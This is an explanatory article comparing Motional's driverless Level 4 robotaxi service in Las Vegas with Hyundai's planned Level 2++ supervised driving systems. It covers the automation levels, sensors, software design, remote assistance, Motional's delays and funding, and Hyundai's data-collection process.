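# Why Hyundai's Level 4 robotaxis reach US streets before its Level 2++ personal cars

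## What Hyundai launched, what it postponed, and what the levels mean

Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean company behind the Hyundai, Kia and Genesis brands, is developing automated driving for robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and for personal cars, in which software will steer through traffic while the owner watches. Motional, a US company that Hyundai founded with the parts maker Aptiv in 2020 and now controls, builds the robotaxi's driving system. 42dot, Hyundai's software subsidiary in South Korea, works on Atria AI, the system for personal cars.

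On 2 December 2026 Motional began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric cars with no human driver. Hyundai's personal cars will not drive themselves through city streets until the second half of 2028, and even then their owners will have to supervise. The order looks backwards, because the robotaxi is classed as Level 4, which needs no driver, and the personal car only as Level 2, which does. The day after the launch, Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, still said of Tesla and Chinese cars that "it is true that we are lagging behind" (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*).

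### The Las Vegas service

When a passenger orders an UberX, Uber Electric, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric ride, Uber may send a Motional car at the same fare as a car with a human driver. The passenger can refuse it, or change a setting in the app to make a match more likely. Motional has no passenger app, so passengers can book its cars only through Uber, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026).

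The cars run from noon to 10 p.m. every day. They serve casino pickup zones on the Strip, venues downtown and some shopping districts, according to Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. In March 2026, when Motional and Uber were preparing a service with a human operator behind the wheel, Insurance Journal (2026) gave a more exact list of Resorts World, Encore at the Wynn, the Westgate resort, downtown and Town Square, a shopping centre near the airport. Those zones may have changed since.

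The service reportedly excludes highways and the airport itself, and leaving out the airport is a significant limitation in a city that depends on visitors. The information about these exclusions comes from AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), a machine-written summary of other outlets' reports, so it deserves some caution.

The fleet is tiny. Dnistran wrote of "a handful" of vehicles at launch, and AiSeek reports fewer than two dozen in the Uber app. Motional told Dnistran that it aims to have hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026, but that target includes cars for testing and development, and Motional has no clear date for driverless cars in Pittsburgh. The target is therefore a poor guide to how many cars a passenger in Las Vegas will be able to hail.

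Motional reports more than one million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, meaning miles driven by software, whether or not someone was in the driver's seat. Nam ties these miles to the pilot that Motional had run since 2022 with safety operators, who sit in the driver's seat ready to take over. According to AiSeek, the total includes miles with operators aboard, and Motional has not disclosed how many miles its cars drove without one. The total is evidence that Motional's software has had a good deal of practice on these streets, but it can't serve as the safety record of a driverless car.

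The car's official credentials also don't measure how well its software drives. The Ioniq 5 has a Top Safety Pick+ rating from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' research body, and five stars from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The robotaxi is also certified under the federal standards for vehicle equipment and crash protection. Chung expects bodies such as NHTSA to begin evaluating autonomous vehicles only in two to two and a half years, when more of them are on the road.

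Motional began offering rides in these cars through Uber in Las Vegas in December 2022, with operators at the wheel, but missed its goal of offering driverless public rides in 2023. It returned to the Uber app in March 2026, again with operators, and said it expected to remove them by the end of the year. It did so on schedule, but after its rivals. Amazon's Zoox had started charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, and Alphabet's Waymo followed in September.

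### The dates for personal cars

Hyundai set out its plan for personal cars on 11 September 2026, at 42dot's headquarters in Seongnam, south of Seoul. The group will use its own driving software as well as software from Nvidia, the US chip company. *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029* (Lee, 2026) gives the following dates.

| Hyundai's label | Driving software | Where the driver may let go of the wheel | Target |
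|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2+ | Nvidia | Highways | First half of 2028 |
| Level 2++ | Nvidia | Highways and city streets | Second half of 2028 |
| Level 2++ | Atria AI (Hyundai's own) | Highways and city streets | Second half of 2029 |

Some coverage of the Las Vegas launch has reduced this to a single delay. The web summary of The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026), for example, refers to "a delay until 2028" for personal cars. But Hyundai announced the schedule in September, nearly three months before the robotaxi launch, and did not push it back in December. The 2028 date also applies only to the cars with Nvidia's software, which Hyundai is using to reach the market sooner. Hyundai's own system is due in 2029. Park Min-woo, 42dot's chief executive, said the group could potentially move faster but had deliberately chosen 2029 to avoid rushing an immature system.

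The gap from the Las Vegas launch is 19 to 25 months for the system planned for the second half of 2028, and 31 to 37 months for the one planned for the second half of 2029. Both ranges assume that Hyundai meets its targets. They run to the start of mass production, not to delivery to American buyers, and the roadmap as Lee reported it does not specify which countries come first.

Hyundai's US cars already have a more modest form of driver assistance, sold as Highway Driving Assist. On a highway, it keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and a second version can help with a lane change after the driver signals. Drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road throughout. The first step on the new schedule lets them take their hands off the wheel, but they still have to watch the road in both the first and second steps.

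### Who drives, and who is the fallback

The levels come from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving systems into six classes by how they divide the work between person and machine. The "fallback" is whoever must act when the system fails or meets something it cannot handle.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
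|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human and system share the work | Human | Human |
| 2 | System | Human | Human, at any moment |
| 3 | System, under set conditions | System | Human, after a request to take over |
| 4 | System, within a defined domain | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

If a camera fails at 40 miles an hour, the driver of a Level 2 car should already be watching the road and must take over at once, whether or not a warning sounds. In a Level 3 car, the system prompts the driver to take over and allows a short time to respond, since the driver may have been looking at a screen. In a Level 4 car, such as the Ioniq 5 robotaxi, the system must detect the fault, slow down and stop in a reasonably safe place by itself, because the passengers have no driving duties.

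Level 2+ and Level 2++ are industry labels for better versions of Level 2, and they do not appear in the standard. As the first table shows, Hyundai uses Level 2+ for hands-free driving on highways and Level 2++ for hands-free driving in cities as well. In both, the human is still the driver. A Level 2++ car could cross a whole city without any correction from its owner and still be Level 2, because the owner had to be ready to make one.

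A higher level doesn't mean a system is harder to build, because the levels don't measure how many roads it can handle, or in what weather. A slow shuttle that only drives around one car park could qualify as Level 4 if it can stop safely by itself when something goes wrong. Software that can turn left across traffic in any American city is arguably a greater feat of driving, but it is Level 2 if someone has to watch it. Experts consulted by The Korea Daily likewise say that Hyundai's Level 4 technology is not necessarily more difficult than its Level 2++ technology.

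On the same roads and in the same conditions, however, Level 4 is clearly harder than Level 2++, since the system must also handle the rare cases that a supervising driver would otherwise catch. Level 4 becomes easier only when its developer can limit the roads and conditions the system must drive in.

Developers make that choice by defining the operating domain, which is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and hours in which they design a system to drive. Motional's service runs in named districts for ten hours a day and reportedly excludes highways, which gives a rough idea of its cars' operating domain. But a company may offer rides in only part of the area its cars can handle, and the limits of the Uber service at launch do not cover everywhere Motional's cars may operate.

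A Level 2 system also has an operating domain, such as highways for Level 2+, but a carmaker has less freedom to keep it small. Motional can decline a trip to the airport, and Uber will send a human driver instead. Someone who buys a car for its hands-free city driving will expect it to work in their own city. Hyundai and Kia together sell more than 7 million vehicles a year in about 190 countries. Hyundai has not promised Level 2++ in all of them, but even a fraction of that market has far more junctions, road markings and driving habits than the Strip and downtown Las Vegas. Such a wide domain is possible because the owner takes the wheel when the system cannot handle a situation.

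### Sensors and software

Motional's Ioniq 5 carries more than 30 sensors, according to The Korea Daily. They are of three main types. Cameras record colour and fine detail, so the system depends on them to read traffic lights and signs. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from an object's apparent size and movement, which is harder in glare or darkness.

Radar measures distance directly by sending out radio waves and timing their echoes. It also measures how fast an object is approaching, because motion shifts the frequency of the returning wave. Rain and fog affect radar much less than cameras, but its picture of the scene is coarse.

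Lidar does something similar with pulses of laser light. The distance to an object is the speed of light multiplied by half the pulse's round-trip time. An echo from a car 50 metres away returns in about a third of a microsecond. Many thousands of these measurements form a detailed three-dimensional picture by day or night, though heavy rain, fog or snow can degrade it.

Cameras, radar and lidar tend to fail in different conditions, so a driverless car carries all three. If low sun blinds a camera, the radar and lidar still detect the truck ahead. In a supervised car, the driver provides much of that backup, so makers of Level 2++ systems typically cut back on expensive sensors such as lidar and rely mainly on cameras.

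Software then has to turn the sensor data into movement. In a modular design, engineers divide the job into stages and connect them by hand. One program identifies the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, another plans a path, and the last works the steering, accelerator and brakes. If a delivery truck blocks the lane, the first stage labels it a truck, the second predicts that it will stay put, and the planner applies a rule about when the car may cross the centre line to pass. Engineers can inspect each stage separately to find the one that went wrong. But they have to foresee the situations that need rules, and an error in an early stage spreads to the later ones.

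An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one neural network that takes in sensor data and produces a driving path or a set of commands. Developers train the network on a great many recorded drives and adjust it until its output resembles good driving. Nobody writes a rule for the parked truck, because the recordings include people steering around such trucks. This approach can cover situations that no engineer thought to list, but it also makes it much harder to explain why the car did something or to guarantee what it will do next time.

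The Korea Daily associates the end-to-end approach with Level 2++ cars, which it says work from camera footage and ordinary navigation maps. It says robotaxi companies such as Motional and Waymo set many driving rules in advance, based on high-precision maps. Hyundai's plan fits the description of Level 2++ cars, since Atria AI is an end-to-end system. The distinction is less clear for robotaxi companies, which the newspaper says have recently been adopting end-to-end methods while often keeping separate rules, because nobody is in the car to intervene. Motional described its own system in March as "AI-first".

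The same article offers the most direct explanation so far of why Hyundai's robotaxi came first. It relies largely on unnamed experts and an unnamed industry insider; the one specialist it names is Jeon Byung-wook, who heads research on AI and autonomous driving at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute. It gives four reasons:

- The driver of a Level 2++ car must supervise it and bears the liability for an accident, whereas the manufacturer or transport operator takes responsibility for a Level 4 car.
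- A robotaxi works in a restricted area, so its developers can train it intensively on the local roads and traffic.
- The two products use different software, built for different sets of sensors, and Jeon considers their AI models impossible to share.
- A robotaxi can save the cost of a human driver, while a personal car has to sell at a price that leaves little room for expensive sensors.

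## How Motional's robotaxi drives without a person

Suppose a passenger orders a ride from Resorts World, a casino at the northern end of the Strip, to the shops at Town Square, a few miles south. An Ioniq 5 pulls into the casino's ride-hailing zone, and the passenger unlocks it with the Uber app and gets in. Dnistran reports that the touchscreens offer English, Spanish, French or Korean. The doors close by themselves, but the car keeps its steering wheel and pedals, according to George (2026), in *Hyundai Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Service*. Motional's *Safety Drives Us* describes a system that ignores a passenger who grabs the wheel, shows a warning and can stop the car. Once the doors are shut and the seat belts fastened, the passenger starts the ride, and software does all the driving.

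### Sensors and the map

Before the car can leave the pickup zone, its software needs the car's exact position and a current picture of everything around it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Motional to roll dice in Las Vegas for Ioniq 5 robotaxi launch* lists 29 sensors that supply this picture: 13 cameras, 11 radars, four short-range lidars and one long-range lidar. Motional says the car has more than 30, possibly because the two counts differ on what qualifies as a sensor. In *Rethinking the Role of Radars as Robotaxis Mature* (2023), Laura Major, now Motional's chief executive, also listed microphones and GPS equipment.

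The sensors cover the full circle around the car and reach up to 300 metres, according to Motional. The car takes about 15 seconds to travel that far at 45 miles an hour. The sensors' fields of view overlap, so the car still has a complete view if something briefly blocks one of them, according to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), a public account of the company's safety practices. Microphones detect sirens, which can reach the car before any camera has a view of the emergency vehicle.

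Las Vegas is difficult for cameras because of its many enormous screens showing faces and coloured lights. A giant face on a screen can look like a person in a camera image, but the lidar measures a flat surface there, so the combined data point to a screen. Motional's staff describe this kind of cross-checking in *Keeping Focus*, and say they also train the system to distinguish traffic lights from the glow of the signs behind them.

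The car also carries a detailed map of lanes, traffic controls and places for pedestrians, such as crosswalks. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres among tall buildings, enough to place the car in the wrong lane, so robotaxis typically refine their position by matching what the sensors detect against the map. The map also shows things that are hard to work out on the spot, such as where a lane goes on the far side of a wide junction. The car relies on its sensors to detect anything that has changed since the map was last updated, such as a delivery truck in the lane or new traffic cones.

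### From detection to a path

The software combines the sensor data into a three-dimensional model of the scene, which it uses to identify objects, predict their movements and plan a path. In January 2026, for example, a taxi tried to cut in as a robotaxi carrying a Korea JoongAng Daily reporter entered the driveway of the Mandalay Bay hotel. The robotaxi stopped and then changed lanes without the safety operator touching the wheel. To do this, the software had to identify the taxi, predict from its movement that it was about to cut in, and find a path that did not depend on the taxi giving way. It also had to keep updating its prediction, since the taxi driver could have changed his mind.

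Motional used to do much of this with many small neural networks, each trained for one task. Major explains in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* (2025) that each network needs its own data, evaluation and fixes for unusual cases, and that Motional would have to repeat that work whenever it entered a new city. Motional's replacement is a Large Driving Model, a bigger network that learns from a much wider range of driving and does the work of several specialised ones.

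Summaries of Motional's technical posts describe several models: one unified network for tracking objects, a larger one for predicting behaviour, and a learned planner that replaces a rule-based one. The company trains its system partly on recorded examples and partly by trial and error in simulation.

Sources disagree about how far the change has gone. In July 2025, Major wrote that Motional had already rebuilt its software around Large Driving Models. Six months later, Hyundai's *How Motional's Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible Reality* (2026) described the move to these models as still under way. The diagram in Motional's self-assessment has separate blocks for perception, localisation, planning and control, and Major told George that Motional combines rule-based software with end-to-end models. The car in Las Vegas is therefore best understood as a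 hybrid in which learned networks handle most of the driving, but engineers can still inspect the data passed between stages.

### When something goes wrong

Motional's robotaxi has an emergency braking system that runs alongside the main driving software as a backup for some of its mistakes. The system has its own sensors and control hardware. If the planner failed to slow down for a stopped bus, the emergency system should brake anyway. It is designed for collisions ahead, so it would not help much with an unsafe lane change.

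The car also checks for broken equipment and has backup braking, steering and power. Two controllers pass the software's commands to the vehicle and monitor its condition. If the vehicle loses contact with them, it can start braking without an instruction.

None of this shows that the car planned a sensible path. Even with perfect hardware and a clear road ahead, it can still misjudge whether a pedestrian means to cross. Preventing such errors depends mainly on the quality of the driving software and how well Motional has tested it.

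When the car can't continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic move to the safest state available. Depending on the fault, this ranges from a gentle, controlled stop to full braking. After a serious fault, the car is designed to stay out of autonomous service until staff have reviewed and cleared it. Even the safest available state may be inconvenient or create a new danger, for example if the car stops in a busy lane on the Strip.

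When a robotaxi is working properly but meets a confusing situation, staff at a centre in Las Vegas can help. Samuel Wempe, who handles Motional's government relations, described their work in a letter of 3 March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned several companies about remote assistance. The letter is in the same file as Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the reply from the driverless trucking company Aurora.

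In Wempe's example, the car encounters unusual traffic controls in a pickup area. It stops and sends the remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked area. The car's software then checks its surroundings again and follows the suggestion only if the path is clear.

Remote agents can't steer, brake or accelerate the car, but they can tell it to stop or move to a safer spot. If the connection drops during a session, the car comes to a safe stop on its own. If an agent can't solve the problem, Motional may send someone in person.

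Remote help is therefore part of running the service, even though the car shouldn't need it to avoid a crash. Wempe reports that about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. He attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. This is encouraging, but the figures are shares of all interactions, and other kinds of request may have grown. Markey asked the companies how often their vehicles need help, but Wempe's letter doesn't include a rate, so it is hard to tell how much human labour the driverless service still requires.

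### Why a limited area makes the task smaller

A casino pickup zone is difficult to drive in because taxis cut in, people step out with luggage, and drivers stop where they like. But the zone's location is fixed, and Motional knows in advance that its cars will have to use it. In March, Motional (2026) said its system could handle hundreds of pickup and drop-off locations in Las Vegas.

Engineers can map the entrance to such a zone, its lanes, its signs and the spots where cars may stop. Test cars can then visit at noon, in the evening and during a convention to record how people behave there. If a taxi cuts in and the car reacts badly, engineers can replay the event in simulation with new software to see whether the car responds better. They can also simulate variations too dangerous to try with real people. Motional puts every major software release through 15 years' worth of simulated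 driving. If a zone still proves too hard, the company can exclude it and pick passengers up somewhere else.

Much of what the car learns this way will be useful elsewhere, but some of it is local. Korea JoongAng Daily's reporter encountered jaywalkers and delivery trucks stopped in the wrong places, which a system that has driven the same streets thousands of times has had practice handling. Hyundai Motor Group also cites Las Vegas's stable weather and relatively friendly rules for autonomous driving as reasons for choosing the city. Motional's test cars have encountered sandstorms there, while snow, sleet and fog were problems in Pittsburgh.

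Motional has gradually widened the area where its cars drive. When it first tested them with nobody at the wheel, in 2021, it was allowed to test anywhere in Las Vegas but kept to residential streets in daylight, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, according to The Robot Report. It expanded to the casino zones later.

The driverless service reportedly still excludes the airport and highways. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) cites TechCrunch for the airport exclusion, which is better support than AiSeek's summary. The sources for the highway exclusion are weaker and include Faisal's *Motional Goes Fully Driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026).

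Even if the highway report is right, the cars may still be able to drive on highways. In January, a robotaxi with a safety operator aboard handled dense highway traffic during a demonstration for Tech Brew's *Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road* (2026). More likely, Motional wants more evidence before it lets the car drive on highways with nobody at the wheel. A mistake at 65 miles an hour does more harm, and highways have fewer good places to stop.

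Testing also works better when the area is small. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), commissioned by the British government, concludes that a self-driving system tested only in Greenwich and Coventry should not be approved for a route in Milton Keynes, where it has never driven. The range of possible roads is so large that approval to drive anywhere will not be feasible for the foreseeable future. A robotaxi company can accept that restriction and add one district at a time.

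Major is more optimistic about moving between cities. She told Tech Brew that if the next city has different traffic lights, Motional can collect some data, train the model and operate safely there. That would make expansion much cheaper. But Motional carries the public without an operator only in Las Vegas, so it has not yet shown that the method works as easily as she describes.

Keeping the car within a mapped area doesn't prevent unexpected events there. A mattress can fall off a truck on a street the car has driven a thousand times, or a police officer can wave traffic through a red light. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that industry safety standards focus on specific, identified hazards and carry over assumptions from human-supervised vehicles. Removing the driver greatly enlarges the safety problem, especially in an open world, where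 designers can't list every hazard in advance.

Mapping and repetition deal well with permanent features and common behaviour, but they help much less with rare events, which a human driver would otherwise have to handle. This seems to be the main limit on the small-area argument. Even on the demonstration route, Tech Brew's reporter experienced one sudden stop, when an oncoming vehicle tried to turn at the same time as the robotaxi. The car was moving again within seconds, but nobody could have predicted the other driver's decision from a map.

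### Major's case against relying on end-to-end models alone

Rare events also explain Major's choice of software. In July 2025 she argued that an end-to-end model by itself can reach "80-90% - maybe even 95%" of a solution, which is too little to remove the driver. She thinks engineers can't see enough of what happens inside such a model to reach the expected safety standard in important unusual cases. The older approach of using many specialised models performs well but costs too much to maintain and extend. Major wants fewer, larger models that engineers can still inspect, with safety backstops around them.

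She doesn't explain what the percentages measure. They could refer to trips, in which case 95% would mean one failed trip in twenty, or to types of traffic situation, in which case the missing 5% might come up once a week or once a year. The numbers are best read as an executive's rough judgement, from a company that was promoting its own middle path against competitors with a purer end-to-end approach.

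The reasoning is stronger than the numbers. A supervising driver can handle the cases a model gets wrong, so a model can be good enough for a supervised car well before it is good enough for a robotaxi, even on the same street.

Russell Ong, who used to work for Zoox and now leads product management at the data company iMerit, told Tech Brew that it can be hard to understand why an AI system made a decision, and therefore hard to validate its processes publicly.

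Motional has worked with MIT to make neural networks' decisions easier to interpret. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* calls these networks "black boxes" and presents the research, which was published in Nature. An explanation of why a car stopped would help engineers find faults, but it wouldn't by itself prove that the car will stop correctly next time.

Major supports end-to-end driving as a goal. In January 2026 she told the Korean press that Motional was working towards an end-to-end system that meets Level 4 safety standards. She said nobody had built one yet and that she expected Motional to be first. But she objects to depending on such a model before engineers can check it well enough. Better models or better inspection tools could weaken that objection.

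### Three years late

The choice of software is also a big reason the robotaxi took so long. Motional grew out of nuTonomy and Ottomatika, two start-ups that came out of MIT and Carnegie Mellon University in the early 2010s and became part of what is now Aptiv. In March 2020, Hyundai and Aptiv set up Motional as an equal joint venture worth $4 billion. By then, Aptiv's cars had been carrying Lyft passengers in Las Vegas with safety operators for about two years.

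Motional missed its 2023 date for a driverless public service, which it had promised on both Lyft and Uber (for Uber, in Motional, 2022). According to its self-assessment, the company did run rides on the Uber network that year with nobody in the driver's seat, but only for passengers it had selected in advance, while the public still rode with an operator.

In early 2024, Aptiv said it would stop funding Motional because bringing robotaxis to market was expensive and the path to profit uncertain. It expected its share of Motional's losses to reach about $340 million that year. The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that Hyundai then committed $923 million, which headlines often round to $1 billion. Only $475 million of that went into Motional. The other $448 million bought shares from Aptiv, raising Hyundai's stake to about 85%.

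Motional stopped all commercial rides and deliveries, shelved its plans for a driverless service with its next generation of technology, and cut about 550 jobs, roughly 40% of its staff. Major presents the pause as a technical decision. She says Motional already had a safe driverless system in 2024 but couldn't afford to extend it from city to city, and that advances in AI offered a solution. The Next Web puts more emphasis on the loss of Aptiv's money. The two accounts are compatible, since a system that was too expensive to expand would also have been hard to finance. But Motional never ran a public driverless service with that system, so there is only the company's word that it was safe.

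The rebuild took about two years. In late 2025, Motional began driving its employees around Las Vegas with operators aboard, and Major rode with nobody at the wheel that December. *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026) reports that driverless testing was under way in the city by February 2026. Public rides with operators resumed in March, and the operators left the cars in December 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily puts Hyundai's total investment at roughly $3 billion.

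Motional's driverless service was about three years late against its original date of the end of 2023. Had it launched on time, it would have beaten Hyundai's first city-driving personal cars by about four and a half to five years, even if those cars arrive on schedule in the second half of 2028. Delays on both sides have left the gap at roughly two years.

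## How Hyundai's planned driver assistance works and learns

Hyundai's Level 2++ personal cars will have to handle far more streets than Motional's robotaxi, with far less equipment. An owner commuting from a suburb to an office downtown might set the destination, let go of the wheel and watch the road while the car changes lanes, stops at lights and makes turns. If the car headed for a lane closed for roadworks, she would take over.

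Hyundai plans two systems that work this way. Nvidia's software will drive the first and Hyundai's own Atria AI the second.

### The Nvidia-based system

Drive Hyperion 10 is a reference design, a ready-made combination of computer, sensors and software that a carmaker can adapt instead of choosing and testing every part itself. Nvidia announced the full version in October 2025 as a basis for cars up to Level 4. It has two Drive AGX Thor computers, 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Ultrasonic sensors detect objects within a few metres by timing the echoes of high-pitched sound, so they help mainly with parking.

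Hyundai's first cars on this platform will have cameras, ultrasonic sensors and a radar but no lidar, according to KSL's *Hyundai Motor to roll out in-house driver-assist system in 2029*, a Reuters report on the September briefing. The report doesn't specify how many cameras or which computer the cars will have, so Nvidia's full specification is a poor guide to what buyers will get.

Park Min-woo, who leads 42dot and Hyundai's work on automated driving, said the company was considering lidar for Level 3 cars. He explained that "if one sensor fails, others must be able to maintain safe operation". In a Level 2++ car, the driver is part of that backup, for example by reading a traffic light when low sun blinds the front camera.

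NVIDIA (2026) set out the division of work in March. Nvidia contributes the computing platform, the driving software and the infrastructure for training AI models. Hyundai contributes the vehicles, their other software and driving data from its fleet. Nvidia's technology will go into "select vehicles", which affects how quickly Hyundai can gather data from its customers.

A disclaimer in Kia's version of the March announcement left the structure, scope and timeline to a separate agreement. Hyundai has since given dates, and Park said in September that the two companies would design the technology together. It is still unclear who would be responsible for fixing the software if the cars kept misjudging a certain kind of junction. Hyundai will use data from the Nvidia-based cars to train Atria.

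### Atria AI on the streets of Seoul

42dot tests Atria in an Ioniq 6 with eight cameras and one radar. Two of the cameras are in the windscreen, four are along the sides and one fisheye camera is at each end, according to *Eight Cameras Through Central Seoul* (Kim, 2026), a Korean newspaper report. The radar is in the front bumper, and a computer in the glovebox processes the data. Motional's robotaxi has 29 sensors by Korea JoongAng Daily's count, including five lidars.

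The test car also has a driver-facing camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, according to Choi's (2026) on-site report in Korean, *Cameras Watch Instead of Human Eyes*.

Atria is an end-to-end system, in which one trained network links sensor data to the car's path and movements. At a left turn across traffic, for example, Atria has no written rule about safe gaps and relies on what the network learned from recorded turns.

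In September 2026 Hyundai played video of the test car driving in Seoul, at what Hyundai Motor Group (2026) billed as its first showcase of Level 2++. 42dot had already released a driving video of Atria after its previous chief executive resigned, according to The Korean Car Blog's *Hyundai Motor Group's 42dot Unveils New Atria AI Autonomous Driving Video*.

The main route began in Pangyo, the district south of Seoul where 42dot is based. It followed two expressways, crossed the Dongjak Bridge and ended in the old city centre at Gwanghwamun. Other clips, each a single take, showed the Gangnam district in the morning rush hour and Pangyo in the rain. Hyundai also presented ten difficult situations, including cars parked at the roadside, vehicles cutting in and left turns without a dedicated signal.

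Some of these scenes are hard for a car that relies on cameras. In one, stopped vehicles blocked the view of a side entrance, and the test car slowed early for a vehicle coming out of it. In another, it turned left at a flashing signal in the rain with the wipers crossing the windscreen. It also slowed for a pedestrian walking towards it and moved over to leave room.

The video shows that Atria can handle these situations, but not how reliably. Choi points out that Hyundai chose the footage and that reporters did not ride in the car. Even a long drive without an intervention is weak evidence of reliability. If a driver had to intervene at random points, once every 50 miles on average, about two out of three 20-mile drives would still pass without an intervention, and a company could film one of those. Ham (2026) likewise cautions in *Handling Cut-ins and Unprotected Left Turns in Central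 Seoul* that a test drive without an intervention doesn't mean the car can do without a supervisor.

42dot is also developing vision-language-action models, which combine camera images, reasoning in language and driving in one model. If a worker in front of some cones waves traffic to the left, such a model could first describe the scene as something like "lane closed, worker directing cars left" and then use that description to choose a path. Hyundai hopes this step will improve decisions in complicated scenes and make them easier to explain. The explanation would need checking, however, because a model can produce a sensible description and still base its steering on something else.

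The extra reasoning also takes computing time. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels nearly seven metres in half a second, so a model that works well in a data centre may be too slow on a car's onboard computer. 42dot is testing the new models in simulation and plans to put them in real vehicles between late 2026 and early 2027, while continuing to develop Atria's existing design. In August, Lee Kyung-min, an executive vice president at Hyundai's autonomous driving centre, said in Financial News' *Now Is the 'Manhattan Moment' for Autonomous Driving* (2026) that the methods were largely settled and companies now just had to deliver the service. That seems premature, because Hyundai had not yet tried this type of model on the road.

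### Why city driving anywhere is a broad task

A supervising driver makes mistakes less dangerous, but doesn't reduce the number of situations the car will meet. The driver also has to notice a mistake in time, which is fairly easy if the car drifts slowly towards the kerb and much harder if it suddenly pulls out in front of a bus. A car that needs correcting every mile would probably be more tiring to drive than one without driver assistance.

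Motional can send test cars through a casino driveway hundreds of times before it accepts a passenger there, but Hyundai can't do that for every street its customers might use. Its personal cars will also lack the detailed map that robotaxis use. An ordinary navigation map can show a left turn at the next junction, but it may not show which of three lanes allows the turn, where to stop or which traffic light applies. The software has to work that out from camera images in the few seconds before the junction, perhaps with a truck hiding the sign.

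Traffic rules also vary by place. In South Korea, a driver may generally turn left on a plain green light only where a sign allows it, while in most of the United States a plain green light is enough if the driver gives way to oncoming traffic. Most American cities allow a right turn on red after a full stop, but New York City generally forbids it. A network trained only on drives in Seoul could handle the car well in New York and still break the law. It needs local training data, information about local rules, or both.

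Hyundai plans to complete the driving, parking and active safety functions in 2027, according to *Cars Without Self-Driving Won't Sell* (Choi, 2026), a Korean report on the September briefing. The company will then concentrate on rare cases in 2028 and prepare for safety certification in North America, Europe and elsewhere in 2029. Its engineers have to do all this with sensors and a computer that can fit in a car for sale to the public.

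Other manufacturers already sell cars with Level 2++, and Lee Kyung-min said that three out of 20 new cars launched in China have it. The breadth of the task therefore doesn't fully explain why Hyundai's Level 2++ cars are due after its robotaxis.

### From a difficult scene to a software update

Hyundai expects to cover this range of streets by learning from a lot of driving. It calls the process a data flywheel, a cycle in which cars record the road, engineers use the recordings to improve the software, and cars running the improved software record more.

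Hyundai collects driving data with about 40 cars based on the Ioniq 5. Each carries up to 12 cameras, five radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a roof lidar. The lidar can be useful even though the first personal cars won't have one. If a collection car records a cyclist coming out from behind a parked van, for example, the lidar measures the distance to the cyclist, and developers can use that measurement to train a network to estimate distance from camera images alone.

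An Atria test car could also meet the cyclist. When something unexpected happens during automated driving, the car's recorder automatically saves 15 seconds of data around the event and sends them to a server over the mobile network. Engineers can then examine why the car slowed down or which object it misidentified.

Next, Hyundai has to find the useful scenes. According to Jeong Seong-gyun, who leads the Atria group at 42dot, about half of the collected data consists of similar scenes, such as driving straight ahead at a steady speed. The network learns very little from more of these. Hyundai therefore uses hard example mining, in which software automatically selects scenes that the AI model misread or had difficulty with and prioritizes them for training.

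After training, engineers test the new version in simulation. Hyundai uses a method called 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene from a huge number of soft, coloured blobs. Engineers can then produce images from positions where the camera never was, for example to repeat the encounter with the car half a metre further left. They can test a near miss many times without putting a real cyclist in danger. But a good result is only reliable if the simulated street and cyclist are realistic enough.

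The new software then goes into a test car at 42dot's workshop. Staff first run a "smoke test", a quick check that the driving functions start and communicate with the car's controllers. If the car passes, it returns to the road, where it may encounter another cyclist in a slightly different place. Once Hyundai sells cars with the system, it can update them over the air with approved versions.

Kwon Jeong-hyun, who heads Hyundai's autonomous driving centre, described the speed of this cycle as a product of four factors:

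Speed = scale × quality × efficiency × operations

Scale is the amount of data, and quality depends on how well Hyundai picks out the hard cases. Simulation contributes to efficiency. Operations include handing work over between teams in South Korea and the United States, which lets development continue around the clock. Because Kwon multiplies the factors, a factor close to zero nearly stops the whole cycle, however large the others are. If Hyundai collected 100 times as much data but became only a hundredth as good at finding the useful parts, the cycle's speed would not change.

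Kwon's formula is a management rule of thumb, and he gave no units for its factors. Doubling the data rarely doubles the improvement, because much of the new data repeats the old. But he is right that a large fleet can't compensate for a broken step elsewhere. He called scale only "potential" and considers selecting hard cases more important.

### Forty cars against billions of miles

Hyundai is nevertheless furthest behind in the scale of its data collection. Each collection car gathers at least 80 hours of data a week, so 40 cars gather about 3,200 hours. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, they would cover 80,000 miles a week, or about 4.2 million miles a year. In slow city traffic at 15 miles an hour, the annual total would be about 2.5 million. If half of the data is repetitive, only about half of either total is of much use for training.

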